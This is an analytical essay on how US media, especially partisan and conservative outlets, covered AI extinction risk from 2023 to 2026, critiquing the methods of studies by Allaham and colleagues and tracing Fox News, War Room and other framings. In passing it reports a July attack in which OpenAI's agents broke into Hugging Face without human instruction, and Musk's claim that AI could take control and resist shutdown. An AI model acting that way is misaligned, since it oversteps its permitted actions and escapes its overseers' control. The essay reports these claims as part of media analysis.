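The prompt in the appendix to the six-country paper doesn't match the method described in the text. It lists 32 categories, including "existential_threats", instead of the MIT ones. That category's definition covers fairness, accountability, transparency and unequal access to AI. It nearly repeats the definition of another category, "ethical_impact", and seems to be a copying mistake.

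The six-country paper doesn't report existential threats separately, whereas the 27-country preprint does, so the prompt may be left over from the earlier work. If GPT-4o received that definition, it probably used the label as well, and "existential threat" is hard to misread. But it could still have put some stories about unequal access in the category. In the US sample, left-biased outlets wrote more about inequality and other economic harms than right-biased ones did, so this mistake would be more likely to inflate the left's 6.8% than the right's 9.1%, and the true gap could be wider than the published one.

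Because so few articles mention existential risk, even a low error rate can make a large share of a classifier's positive results wrong. Suppose a model has perfect recall, meaning it finds every article that mentions existential risk, but also wrongly flags 2% of the articles that don't. If it flags 6.8% of all articles, nearly 2 of those 6.8 percentage points are mistakes. Its precision, the share of flagged articles that do mention the risk, is then only about 72%.

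The six-country paper gives F1 scores, which combine the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-4o averaged 0.90 across the categories on 300 harms that the team had sorted by hand. It scored 1.00 on the AI safety category, with perfect precision and recall. But only about 40 of the 300 harms belonged to that category, judging by how common it is among the US articles. Even though GPT-4o found all of them, its true recall could be as low as 93%. The test also didn't measure whether GPT-4o could tell extinction from an ordinary malfunction, because both belong in the same category.

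### Safety failures in US outlets

The US articles divide by their sites' Media Bias/Fact Check ratings like this:

| Rating | Articles (approx.) | Largest contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 978 | Mashable 347, Slate 120, Vox 100 |
| Left-Center | 4,263 | Business Insider 523, Washington Post 503, CNBC 458 |
| Least Biased | 463 | Benzinga 248, Channel NewsAsia 123, UPI 53 |
| Right-Center | 1,804 | Forbes 836, Fortune 593, Fox Business 248 |
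| Right | 463 | Hot Air 130, NewsBusters 116, Daily Caller 108 |

(The paper's text gives the US total as 7,893, which would make the Right group 458 articles, but its tables give 7,983. The text must have two digits the wrong way round, because at 7,893 the Right-Center group would be smaller than its five largest sites put together.)

The category nearest to catastrophic AI risk is "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 20.1% of the US articles. It contains five kinds of problem:

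- AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones
- AI with dangerous capabilities that could cause mass harm
- AI that is unreliable or not capable enough
- AI whose decisions nobody can explain
- the welfare and rights of AI systems themselves

Only the top two have much to do with catastrophe. The same category includes articles about chatbots making arithmetic errors and articles about the end of humanity.

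Besides being too broad, the safety category is too narrow for counting coverage of catastrophic AI risk, because the MIT scheme puts some catastrophic risks in other categories. It lists the use of AI to make biological or nuclear weapons under misuse by malicious actors, people handing over key decisions to AI under human–computer interaction, and an unsafe race between developers under socioeconomic harms. Allaham and colleagues found a very few left-biased articles about AI advising terrorists on biological weapons, which counted as misuse.

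#### What the test shows

The team used a chi-square test to check whether the share of articles in the safety category varied with political rating. The test compares each group's share with the overall share and gives more weight to larger groups:

chi-square = Σ [group size × (group share − overall share)²] ÷ [overall share × (1 − overall share)]

The test statistic was 16.56 (p = 0.002), so if the articles are independent, the five groups almost certainly didn't all have the same underlying share. But this doesn't show that Left and Right differed from each other. The statistic would also be 16.56 if Left, Right and the other two groups had the same share and Right-Center, which is mostly Forbes and Fortune, were 4.4 points lower.

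By the same formula, with these group sizes and a chi-square of 16.56, Left and Right could differ by at most about 9 percentage points in either direction, and only if the other three groups were all exactly at the average. The formula also comes close to the paper's chi-square for socioeconomic harms, giving about 34.5 from the published group shares, compared with the reported 34.89. Any gap between Left and Right on existential risk was smaller than the ones the team found for discrimination and economic harm.

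#### Extinction on the right, unreliable software on the left

Within the safety category, Allaham and colleagues found that left-biased outlets focused on AI that didn't work well enough, while right-biased outlets focused on dangerous capabilities that could cause mass harm or extinction. One article in a left-biased outlet reported that ChatGPT lacked a real moral compass and relied on crude guardrails that people could easily break. Examples from right-biased outlets include AI annihilating humankind in "some sort of existential catastrophe" and a loss of control over human civilisation.

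This contrast fits the higher share of existential risk coverage that the preprint found in right-leaning outlets. It also shows that the safety category alone would be misleading, since two outlets could have equal shares while one warned that AI was unreliable and the other that it was too powerful to control. These concerns lead to different remedies, because better testing might satisfy a reader worried about weak guardrails but would do little to reassure someone who thinks AI could take over.

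However, the paper doesn't report how many of the safety articles in either group were about extinction. At the average share of 20.1%, the Right group would have about 93 safety articles and the Left group about 197. If half of the right's and a quarter of the left's were about extinction, the topic would make up twice the share of the right's safety coverage, but the left would still have published slightly more articles on it.

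The summaries also leave out the writer's attitude. GPT-4o was told to list harms that AI has caused or may cause, so a column that mocks the fear of extinction could produce the same summary as one that shares it. The words "some sort of" in the example above might be a trace of scepticism. The count therefore can't separate alarm from dismissal, which matters more for later years, when prominent figures on the American right rejected the risk.

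### Where the language was partisan

The two sides differed much more over other harms:

| Harm | All US articles | Left | Right | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.4% | 36.7% | 25.7% | 34.89 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1% | 36.2% | 43.1% | 84.87 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2% | 24.9% | 36.1% | 116.52 |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 21.6% | 20.8% | 13.55 |

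Left-biased and right-biased outlets meant different things by discrimination, which explains how the right could cover it more despite the earlier finding that worry about social bias explained part of the left's negative tone. Right-biased outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, that ChatGPT might have absorbed a slant against conservatives from Wikipedia, and that moderation software flagged negative comments about women more readily than the same comments about men. Left-biased outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about far-right websites in the data used to train AI.

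Coverage of misuse followed the same pattern, with each side's outlets warning about what its opponents might do with AI. Right-biased outlets reported that the government might use it to "push a leftist agenda" or remove conservative opinion from the internet, while left-biased outlets reported that it could help spread far-right propaganda and baseless claims of voter fraud.

Allaham and colleagues found no partisan language in coverage of safety failures. Right-biased outlets apparently didn't blame the left in their stories about extinction, and left-biased outlets didn't blame conservatives in theirs about weak guardrails. Neither side treated overreliance on AI as a partisan fight either. Left-biased outlets worried about doctors accepting a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, and right-biased outlets worried about loneliness and the loss of human contact.

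This is some evidence that extinction hadn't yet become a partisan subject by October 2024, even though the two sides chose different safety stories. The evidence is limited because the team described examples instead of measuring the language systematically. The quoted phrases also seem to come from GPT-4o's summaries. GPT-4o was told to summarise harms in one neutral sentence, so it might well have removed the insults from an article about extinction. But it left plenty of insults in its summaries of articles about bias, which suggests that the difference is real.

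### Which right-leaning outlets?

The right's higher share of existential risk coverage could be due to tabloid style rather than politics. Tabloid style and right-wing bias overlapped heavily in Horváthová's British sample. The right-biased group drawn from 27 countries may also contain many papers like the Mail and the Sun, in which case its results would partly reflect their popular style.

This explanation doesn't work for the US part of the six-country paper, because five outlets that aren't tabloids supplied 430 of the roughly 463 articles from right-biased outlets. Hot Air and RedState are conservative blogs, the Daily Caller is a political news site, NewsBusters criticises liberal bias in the media, and the Patriot Post is a digest of conservative news and opinion. Fox News and the New York Post, the largest American right-leaning tabloid, can each have supplied no more than 26 articles,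 because any site with more would have displaced the Patriot Post from the group's top five.

The right's focus on extinction and the left's focus on unreliable systems may partly reflect a difference between political bloggers and technology reporters. Political blogs often react to reports that appeared elsewhere, and they pick the ones that will interest or annoy their readers. A warning that AI will kill everyone suits such a post better than a careful report on errors in hospital software. Mashable provides more than a third of the Left group's articles, and a site that reviews gadgets is bound to write about AI that doesn't work properly.

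NewsBusters probably affects the other categories too. It supplies a quarter of the Right group and exists to find liberal bias. The Right group's complaint that AI models favour the Washington Post, NPR and PBS is what one would expect from it. Without NewsBusters, the right's 43.1% for misuse and 36.1% for discrimination might be much lower, and the remaining categories, including safety, would make up a larger share.

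The comparison would change greatly if the right included Right-Center outlets as well as Right outlets such as Hot Air. The combined group would have about 2,267 articles, 74% of them from Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business. Of the five rating groups, Right-Center has the highest share for socioeconomic harms (40.2%) and Right has the lowest (25.7%).

#### Missing articles

The team could download only 17.5% of the links that remained after the Media Cloud filter. The rest were dead or behind a paywall or sign-up page. The sample still includes some paywalled papers, with 366 articles from the New York Times and 503 from the Washington Post. But it can include at most about a dozen from the Wall Street Journal, because Media Bias/Fact Check rates the Journal Right-Center and five other sites supplied nearly all the articles in that group.

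The missing articles affect the two sides differently. Large newspapers on the left lost some articles, but their remaining articles still outnumber all those in the Right group. On the right, the Journal, the main elite newspaper, lost almost all of its articles, while free blogs remained. If the Journal mentioned existential risk less often than Hot Air did, adding its missing articles would lower the right's share. But the Journal might have mentioned the risk more often, because it had many reporters covering the companies whose leaders signed the extinction statement.

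Dead links are a separate problem. Older pages have had more time to disappear, so the sample probably contains too few articles from 2022 compared with 2024. Small sites that closed or reorganised their archives may have lost the most pages.

### Why the figures can't show divergence

The extinction statement came out on 30 May 2023, almost exactly halfway through the 34 months that the two papers cover. Because the preprint's 9.1% and 6.8% pool the whole period, they fit any of these invented histories (assuming equal numbers of articles in each half):

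| History | Right, before → after | Left, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gap | 9.1% → 9.1% | 6.8% → 6.8% | 2.3 → 2.3 |
| Moving apart | 6.2% → 12.0% | 6.0% → 7.6% | 0.2 → 4.4 |
| Moving together | 11.0% → 7.2% | 6.6% → 7.0% | 4.4 → 0.2 |
| Changing places | 12.0% → 6.2% | 4.6% → 9.0% | 7.4 → −2.8 |

In the last case, left-biased outlets would have overtaken the right by 2024, even though the right is ahead in the pooled figures. The later months probably carry more weight in those figures, because AI coverage grew quickly after ChatGPT and older links are more likely to be dead, so the pooled shares probably reflect 2023 and 2024 better than 2022.

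Allaham and colleagues describe their results as signs of polarisation and of an "emerging politicization" of AI risks. They define politicisation by three conditions: different positions on an issue, intense media coverage, and an issue that matters to the public. Their US results support the first condition for discrimination and misuse. But "emerging" implies change over time, which their pooled figures can't show.

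The preprint and the six-country paper also don't confirm each other. The same team took both samples from GDELT for the same months, and the samples probably share many articles. If all 12,385 harm stories in the six-country paper were also in the preprint, they would make up 76% of its sample. An error in the links, the downloads or GPT-4o's reading could therefore appear in both.

Splitting the US articles by date would be of limited help because the Right group is so small. Suppose each half contained about 231 articles from outlets rated Right and 489 from outlets rated Left, and existential risk appeared in roughly 9% and 7% of them respectively. The gap between the two sides would have to change by about 6 percentage points between the halves for the change to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The change in the table's "moving apart" history, in which the right's share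 nearly doubles, would be smaller than that. A proper test would need several times as many right-leaning articles, including those from Fox News, the New York Post and the Wall Street Journal.

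## Conservative US media on AI danger, 2023 to summer 2026

Allaham and colleagues' US sample includes at most 26 Fox News articles and no television or podcasts, where much of the American right argued about AI. The evidence on those programmes is mostly dated quotations, which show what people said better than how often they said it.

Conservative hosts and writers mainly used three frames:

| Frame | The danger | Who is to blame | The remedy |
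|---|---|---|---|
| "Woke" censor | Chatbots suppress or distort conservative views | Left-leaning developers and officials | Politically neutral AI |
| Threat to humanity | AI escapes control or kills people | Companies moving too fast | Oversight, testing or a halt |
| Race with China | China gets the best AI first | Regulators and opponents of data centres | Build faster |

### Tucker Carlson interviews Elon Musk

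Fox News broadcast the first part of Tucker Carlson's interview with Elon Musk on 17 April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, which Musk had signed. Musk said that AI had "the potential of civilizational destruction". Carlson asked whether it could take control and become impossible to turn off. "Yeah, absolutely," Musk replied, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson AI Could 'Absolutely' Take Control Of Civilization*.

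Carlson was at least as worried about AI's political influence as about its destructive power. In Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, he says AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, but that the "deeper problem" is that it would control people's understanding of reality and could lie for political effect. The same article describes ChatGPT as the work of "progressive programmers".

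As a remedy for both problems, Musk planned a chatbot called TruthGPT that would try to understand the universe. He thought such an AI would be unlikely to annihilate humans because they are an interesting part of the universe. Fox's *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight* (Halon, 2023) covers the second part of the interview, in which Musk said AI would probably influence elections and asked for government oversight.

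Other outlets chose different headlines for the same conversation. Of two conservative sites, the Daily Caller News Foundation led with AI taking control of civilisation, and The Daily Wire led with the threat to humanity in *Elon Musk Warns Of Grave Danger That AI Could Pose To Humanity*. The business magazine Fortune ran an Associated Press report that led with the new product, *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023).

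Fox covered extinction at other times that spring too. On 30 March its White House correspondent, Peter Doocy, had asked President Biden's press secretary about a warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, reported for the Independent that she laughed. Fox News Radio interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that stopping AI might require a "shooting war" against a country that refused to comply. Fox's *America's Newsroom* covered the extinction statement the day after its release, in an item that the Center for AI Safety lists as Cohen (2023), *Experts warn artificial intelligence could lead to 'extinction'*.

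Left-leaning outlets took the statement seriously too. The newsletter *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence* praised CNN and the New York Times for focusing on extinction, and noted that nobody laughed this time when the question came up at the White House.

### AI as a "woke" censor

Conservatives were already complaining that ChatGPT was biased when Carlson interviewed Musk. According to *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), the complaint spread after an article in the conservative magazine National Review. Users then posted their own tests. In one, the chatbot declined to write a poem about Donald Trump's good qualities but wrote one praising Biden. The Daily Beast's *Fox Host Laura Ingraham Claims ChatGPT Has Anti-Trump Bias* reported that Ingraham showed a similar pair of poems on her Fox programme and said she feared the chatbot was becoming a tool of the left.

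Airtime followed political lines less closely. CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, a study of the chatbot's first six months, found that CNN and Fox News both gave it more coverage than the left-leaning MSNBC, and that CNBC, a business channel, gave it the most. CNN and Fox both discussed education and jobs, but Fox also raised political bias, and one of its hosts called ChatGPT a "woke superweapon". The coverage totals include all mentions of ChatGPT, so they don't show which channel discussed extinction most.

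Some conservative publications ran pieces doubting the charge that ChatGPT is "woke". *ChatGPT Isn't "Woke"* (July 2023) questioned it for The American Mind's right-wing readers, though the writer called himself a friendly critic of the right and not a member of it.

The frame outlasted the first wave of chatbot stories and became federal policy. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order that barred agencies from buying chatbots with a partisan bias, and said Americans didn't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. Two public radio stations, Michigan Public and WBHM, carried the same report on the order, *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). The order described diversity programmes and related ideas as "an existential threat to reliable AI". A researcher searching for "existential threat" could easily miscount this argument about political bias as a warning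 of extinction.

### AI as a race with China

Carroll quotes Fox's headline on the signing of Trump's order, in which the president declares that the US "will win global AI race". So the "woke" frame and the race frame were both in use in 2025. The two are compatible, since a viewer who thinks chatbots have a left-wing bias may be even more eager for America to build better ones.

In 2026 Fox's hosts invoked the AI race with China mainly when discussing data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. In February the Fox Business anchor Maria Bartiromo asked how a proposed moratorium on new data centres would help the US beat China, according to Berger's *Fox personalities blame "far-left activists" and China for driving data center opposition*. On 19 May her colleague Stuart Varney said America had "better win" the race. On 27 May Larry Kudlow, a former Trump adviser,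 told Fox Business viewers: "You're against data centers, you are for China."

On 11 May the investor Kevin O'Leary told Fox's Maria Bartiromo that local opponents of his planned data centre in Utah were proxies for the Chinese government. Fox programmes repeated the claim for weeks. On 26 June Bartiromo read out an apology saying that neither O'Leary nor Fox had evidence that China funded the opponents he had named (reproduced in Berger, 2026, *Right-wing media are fracturing over widespread backlash to data centers*). Three weeks later she was asking who paid for the protests (The National Memo, *Data Center Battles Forcing Right-Wing Media To Cover Environmental Justice*).

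People can use the race frame and still believe AI is dangerous. Glenn Beck, the founder of The Blaze, defended data centres in June 2026 by asking how people would feel about their grandchildren living "under the thumb of an all-powerful AI that comes from China". Beck's argument rests on roughly the same belief as Yudkowsky's, that AI could become powerful enough to rule people, but supports the opposite policy.

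### The split among right-wing figures

Beck's remark comes from *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers* (July 2026) by Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media. It collects quotations from television, radio and podcasts between 6 April and 13 June 2026, grouped into those from critics of AI and data centres and those from supporters. Media Matters did not explain how it chose the programmes or quotations, or report how many hours its staff reviewed.

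The lists contain twelve critics and nine supporters. That ratio doesn't measure the balance of opinion in conservative media, because the staff could have added names to either side. The lists also don't show how often each person returned to the subject, so someone who voiced alarm in one sentence of a three-hour programme counts the same as a host who did so every night.

Of the twelve critics listed, only the podcaster Megyn Kelly clearly warned about human survival, saying on 18 May that there was too little discussion of the "existential threat" AI could pose to human life. Carlson, by then also a podcaster, came close when he spoke of "a slave state run by machines", but he was summarising what AI developers themselves predicted. Alex Jones said that "globalists" were using AI to replace people. The other critics mostly talked about jobs, surveillance, electricity, water and noise,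 and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya complained that AI hadn't raised companies' profits.

Several supporters answered those everyday complaints. Ben Shapiro said that growing almonds used far more water than data centres, and that AI would bring prices down. Greg Gutfeld of Fox said AI would create as many jobs as it destroyed. Dan Bongino, a podcaster and former deputy director of the FBI, called the environmental criticism "an op" and said that competition with China left America no choice. A commentator's position on data centres did not show whether they feared extinction from AI. Beck, for example, was on the supporters' list but had signed at least one open letter asking for limits or regulation on AI development.

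Hosts at the same outlet also disagreed, which a single political-leaning rating for each outlet would hide. Shapiro and Matt Walsh both host programmes for The Daily Wire. On 14 May, Walsh asked what good it would do to win the race if AI impoverished millions of people and gave officials and technology companies enormous surveillance powers. Four days later, Shapiro defended the construction boom. Two co-hosts of the PBD Podcast took opposite sides on the same day.

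### Did Fox News change sides?

In a 2026 column, Salon, a left-leaning online magazine, argues that Fox helped create conservative distrust of AI and then had to fight it. By its account, the network's hosts attacked "woke" chatbots in early 2023. Carlson left Fox within days of the Musk interview, and the network lost his more populist alarm about AI. As Trump grew closer to technology companies and they spent more on data centres, the hosts began defending the industry. By August 2026, *Fox & Friends* was telling viewers that the "far left" was behind local opposition to data centres.

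Fox's own output supports the beginning and end of this story fairly well, though its early coverage was broader than Salon suggests. Doocy's question and the Yudkowsky interview were not about "woke" software, and neither involved Carlson.

Media Matters' *Fox Business is framing local data center opposition as a threat* lists reports from the sister channel that were sympathetic to the opposition well into 2026. In May 2025 a West Virginia mayor explained on air how a project might threaten his town's water. That December a host said developers shouldn't "suck up all the energy and suck up all the water" and call it capitalism. On 19 May 2026, the day of Varney's warning about the race, his colleague Dagen McDowell said that "a lot of the opposition is grassroots". These examples suggest a fairly quick change of emphasis in spring 2026, with dissent continuing, more than a steady shift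 over three years.

Media Matters counted claims on Fox News in favour of data centres in the two weeks before and after 18 August 2026, the date of a memo in which the Republican Senate campaign committee warned AI companies about public anger. The claims rose from 39 to 203, according to TechRadar's *Fox News' pro-data center coverage explodes 420% following GOP warning* (2026). Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (2026) revealed the memo, which concerned a Senate race in Ohio.

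increase = (203 − 39) ÷ 39 ≈ 420%

That is a big rise in volume, but the balance may not have changed. TechRadar adds that favourable claims outnumbered unfavourable ones by almost two to one. If that ratio is for the second fortnight, Fox also broadcast roughly 100 claims against data centres in that period. If there were about 20 such claims in the first fortnight, the balance stayed the same and only the amount of coverage changed, growing fivefold.

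The timing doesn't prove that Fox followed the memo either. The National Memo's *Echoing Senate GOP Memo, Fox Targets 'Far Left' Data Center Opposition*, reprinted from Media Matters, notes that *Fox & Friends* attacked the opposition only hours after Axios published the story. But the segment opened with an order on data centres that Pennsylvania's Democratic governor had announced the day before, so the producers had another reason to run it.

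The defence of data centres is unlikely to be an attempt to please the audience, since Fox's own June 2026 poll, cited by Berger, found that 57% of Republicans would oppose one in their area. Loyalty to Trump's policy fits better, as Salon says, and so does a sincere belief in the race with China. The count and the quotations don't show which motive is behind the defence. They also don't show that Fox stopped reporting extinction risk, because they only cover arguments about data centres. Testing that would require counting Fox segments on human extinction in each year since 2023.

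### War Room and The Blaze

Steve Bannon, who worked in Trump's first White House, hosts *War Room* on Real America's Voice. The show is the clearest example of a conservative programme that kept warning about AI while Trump's government promoted it. Salon's *Summoning the demon Steve Bannon stokes fear of an AI apocalypse* (2025) describes him comparing Musk and other technology billionaires to the four horsemen of the Book of Revelation. Joe Allen, a conservative writer on transhumanism (the idea of using technology to go beyond human limits), told Salon he thought Bannon didn't mean the horsemen literally but was much more literal when he called transhumanism a blasphemy.

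A religious objection like that differs from the one in the extinction statement, because a person who thinks that merging people with machines is a sin could object even to an AI that never harmed anyone. Bannon had also spent more than a year warning Trump's supporters about lost jobs, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In a November 2025 clip, posted as Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector* (2025), he called the industry's leaders "totally incompetent" outside a narrow field. So a count of *War Room*'s AI segments would overstate its coverage of catastrophic risk, perhaps by a lot.

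In May 2026 Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies also asked the president to require government testing and approval of powerful AI models before release. Bannon's programme aired reporting on the dispute inside the government as well. In January a reporter for the conservative Daily Signal told him that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention, three of them united against the one that wanted faster development (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*).

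The Blaze's record is more mixed. Beck, its best-known host, took the danger seriously enough to want limits, as his signature shows. But an essay in Blaze Media's magazine treats warnings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as part of a race for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies being regulated. Its concern is that a few big laboratories will keep AI away from everyone else. Stephen Marche, writing from the left in the Guardian, made a similar complaint about self-serving warnings.

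Other conservatives rejected the warnings outright. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, a 2026 newsletter article, compares fear of AI to fear of climate change and notes that the climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed the extinction statement. But its evidence is a finding by Yale researchers of no major disruption to the labour market, which is a fair reply to predictions of mass unemployment but has little bearing on whether a future system could kill people. Conservatives were making the climate comparison months before Trump called existential risk a "hoax" in September 2026.

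### Did coverage follow the party in power?

Carroll's comparison of CNN and Fox News, published by AllSides in December 2025, suggests that it did:

| | Biden's 2023 order | Trump's 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | Aims to "monitor and regulate the risks" of AI | "Are AI models 'woke'? The answer isn't so simple" |
| Fox News | Could "centralize control over tech" | "US will win global AI race" |

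Carroll adds that CNN's article on Trump's order quoted only critics. He argues that the two orders were more alike than the headlines about them, because both presidents feared losing control of AI. He means political control. In his account, Biden worried about unregulated companies and Trump about ideological elites, and neither fear is about AI escaping human control.

The orders also differed in subject, since Biden's was a broad attempt to manage risk, while Trump's concerned political bias in chatbots that the government buys. CNN's headline addresses the claim Trump had made, so the change of tone could come from the change of subject. Carroll's harshest Fox example, a headline calling a Biden order on "woke" AI a "social cancer", dates from February 2023, eight months before the order he is discussing, so it must refer to a different order.

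An order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 allows a fairer comparison. It asks companies to give the government early access to new models so that it can check them for cybersecurity risks, which is much closer to what Biden wanted. If Fox welcomed the order after warning about government control in 2024, that would be stronger evidence of partisanship than any of Carroll's examples.

Over the longer record, the theory that outlets cover AI danger to suit their party fits Fox better than the rest of the right. Fox's correspondent pressed a Democratic White House about human extinction in 2023, and three years later, with Trump in office, Varney called efforts to halt AI development "an attack on American success". But Carlson, Kelly and Bannon warned most insistently about AI under a Republican president, and Carlson criticised Trump by name for encouraging data centres. CNN and the New York Times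 put extinction at the centre of their reports while Biden was president, although playing it down would have suited his party better.

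## US television and partisan websites in September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. He wrote on X that people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". A day later the thread had more than 100 million views, according to *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026), an article on the Argentine news site Infobae. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%.

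On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay in favour of slowing AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a slowdown the same day. On Monday 14 September, Donald Trump rejected the warnings in a series of posts on his social network, Truth Social. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said the people behind it had made the same claim about climate change.

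Many outlets covered these events within days of each other, which makes it easier to compare how they framed the danger. The volume of coverage is much harder to compare because no neutral count of airtime or mentions by network has been found. Media Matters, a progressive watchdog, and the Media Research Center, a conservative one, published quotations and criticism, not minutes of airtime. The closest available evidence on volume is a remark by Brett Neely, an editor, in NPR's *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story is both tough* (2026). He thought Coxon's resignation had changed the pace of NPR's AI coverage, but not necessarily how its journalists covered the subject.

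### The first interviews

Within about a day of resigning, Coxon spoke to NBC, Anderson Cooper on CNN and Bret Baier on Fox News. CBS interviewed him on Thursday 10 September. He also appeared with Ari Melber on MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) and, a week later, on PBS (PBS News, *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns*, 2026).

His message varied little between networks. According to Infobae, he told NBC that today's models posed no significant risk but that models a year away might be very dangerous. On CNN he said the worst that current systems could do was hack something. He then described a future system, equally independent but much more capable, that hacked critical infrastructure or built biological weapons that could cause extinction.

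CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow* has an alarming headline about AI "smart enough to kill us", but the article opens with Coxon's view that today's AI is safe to use, a caveat that a study of headlines like Roe and Perkins's would miss. The article also includes a reply from Anthropic.

Fox's early coverage looked much like other outlets'. Baier interviewed Coxon on *Special Report*, the channel's main evening news programme, on 9 September. Shea (2026) wrote up the interview for Fox's website in *Researcher who departed AI role over fears of racing into extinction*, with a headline about people "begging" for regulation. The next day, Markey (2026) introduced Baier's podcast episode in *One on One* as a warning that AI could pose an existential threat to humanity. Baier also asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on his announcement, and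 Coxon answered, "Not at all."

A Fox News column from the following days, which the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva reposted in Spanish, took a position between alarm and dismissal. The columnist thought the volume of coverage had fed a sense of crisis, and that journalists could hardly judge the threat when AI experts disagreed. But he argued that the problem wasn't just theoretical, citing July's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke in without instructions from a person. He thought some federal regulation was probably necessary, although he wasn't yet very worried about extinction.

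So a Fox viewer who watched only Baier that week heard roughly the same warning as a CNN viewer who watched only Cooper. Researchers comparing the two channels on 9 September alone would have found little sign of a partisan split.

### ABC, NBC and CBS on 14 September

The three big broadcast networks all covered the story prominently on the evening of Trump's posts. Bonilla (2026) called it the "consensus top story" in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, an article for the Media Research Center's website, NewsBusters. Fox News describes the centre as "right-leaning" in *Conservatives say AI chatbots are being weaponized with left-wing media bias*.

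Bonilla accused ABC and NBC of echoing "hysterical fears of an AI Apocalypse", and singled out the introduction by ABC's presenter, David Muir. He thought CBS was more nuanced and let viewers decide for themselves. Four days later, Graham (2026) criticised Muir and NBC's Savannah Guthrie and Tom Llamas in *BROADCAST BIAS*, an opinion column for Fox News. That fits Bonilla's ranking, but it's weak confirmation because Graham is also an editor at the Media Research Center.

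Even if Bonilla's description is accurate, it covers only one evening, and NewsBusters soon described CBS differently. On 30 September, Houck (2026), in *We Are DOOMED*, also for NewsBusters, accused both CBS and ABC of "melting down" over the lack of new regulation from a White House AI summit. CBS may have changed its approach in the intervening two weeks, or it may have been calm about extinction and critical about regulation all along. A viewer who saw only the CBS interview of 10 September might not have found the network especially restrained.

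Bonilla also complained that the networks were campaigning for "regulatory capture" by the AI industry. On that view, a frightening news report is biased towards big technology companies as much as towards the Democrats.

### The comparison with climate change and COVID

On 14 September, Fox's opinion hosts treated AI risk very differently than Baier did in his interview. The fullest collection of their remarks is the National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'*, a reprint of a Media Matters article. It gives dated or attributed quotations but doesn't count the segments that supported or contradicted them.

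Sean Hannity told his radio audience that day that Barack Obama was urging Democrats to "fearmonger" about AI as they had about global warming. Ben Shapiro, on his Daily Wire podcast, called the AI warnings "pretty redolent of the climate change apocalyptic talk". On Fox's panel show *The Five*, Jesse Watters compared them with warnings about refusing the COVID vaccine. Laura Ingraham said later that evening that the AI warnings reminded her of "the first several months of COVID hysteria". Hannity then made both the climate and COVID comparisons on his television programme.

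Hannity and Shapiro argued that people who predict disaster have a bad record. The National Memo objected that the climate has in fact warmed, with more than a decade of record heat. But even if many climate predictions had failed, that would be little evidence about whether companies can control a more capable AI. Those failures would matter more if the same people were making both predictions, which The Dossier had tried to show months earlier. It pointed out that the historian Yuval Noah Harari had warned about ecological collapse before he warned about AI, and that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which runs the Doomsday Clock, lists both dangers. Coxon and Hubinger, however, work on AI and had no comparable public record on climate.

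Watters argued that somebody makes money from every scare. It is reasonable to ask whether Coxon does, but the evidence is mixed. He left Anthropic two months before his shares there would have vested, according to RadarOnline's *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (2026), and still holds shares in OpenAI. Resigning probably cost him money, though a slower race between companies might raise or lower the value of the shares he kept.

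Will Cain, another Fox host, said that vested interests had used fear to set back nuclear power by half a century, and that AI's critics were using the same tactic. His argument is harder to answer with a list of Coxon's qualifications, because excessive caution could do harm even if the danger is real. Answering it would require an estimate of what the world loses by delaying AI, which a short television segment is unlikely to provide.

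#### What else the hosts argued

*Fox News* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), from a newsletter by a critic of the channel, summarises 20 hours of Fox from the week ending 20 September. It describes Greg Gutfeld comparing AI to a kitchen blender and Jesse Watters presenting it as the next human success in a line that includes the Industrial Revolution. Watters expected still to be hosting his show in a couple of years, and joked that if he was wrong nobody would know, "Because we'll all be dead." He allowed that AI might need a little regulation in ten or twenty years.

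Watters also claimed that AI companies were siding with Democrats in case Congress changed hands in November's elections, and that the last such alliance had led social media companies to censor conservatives. This revives the 2023 complaint about "woke" chatbots, with the extinction warning now part of the alleged plot. He described Coxon as aligned with Obama, but there is little evidence for this. According to Decoding Fox News, Obama has also expressed concern about AI, but the two men have no formal connection.

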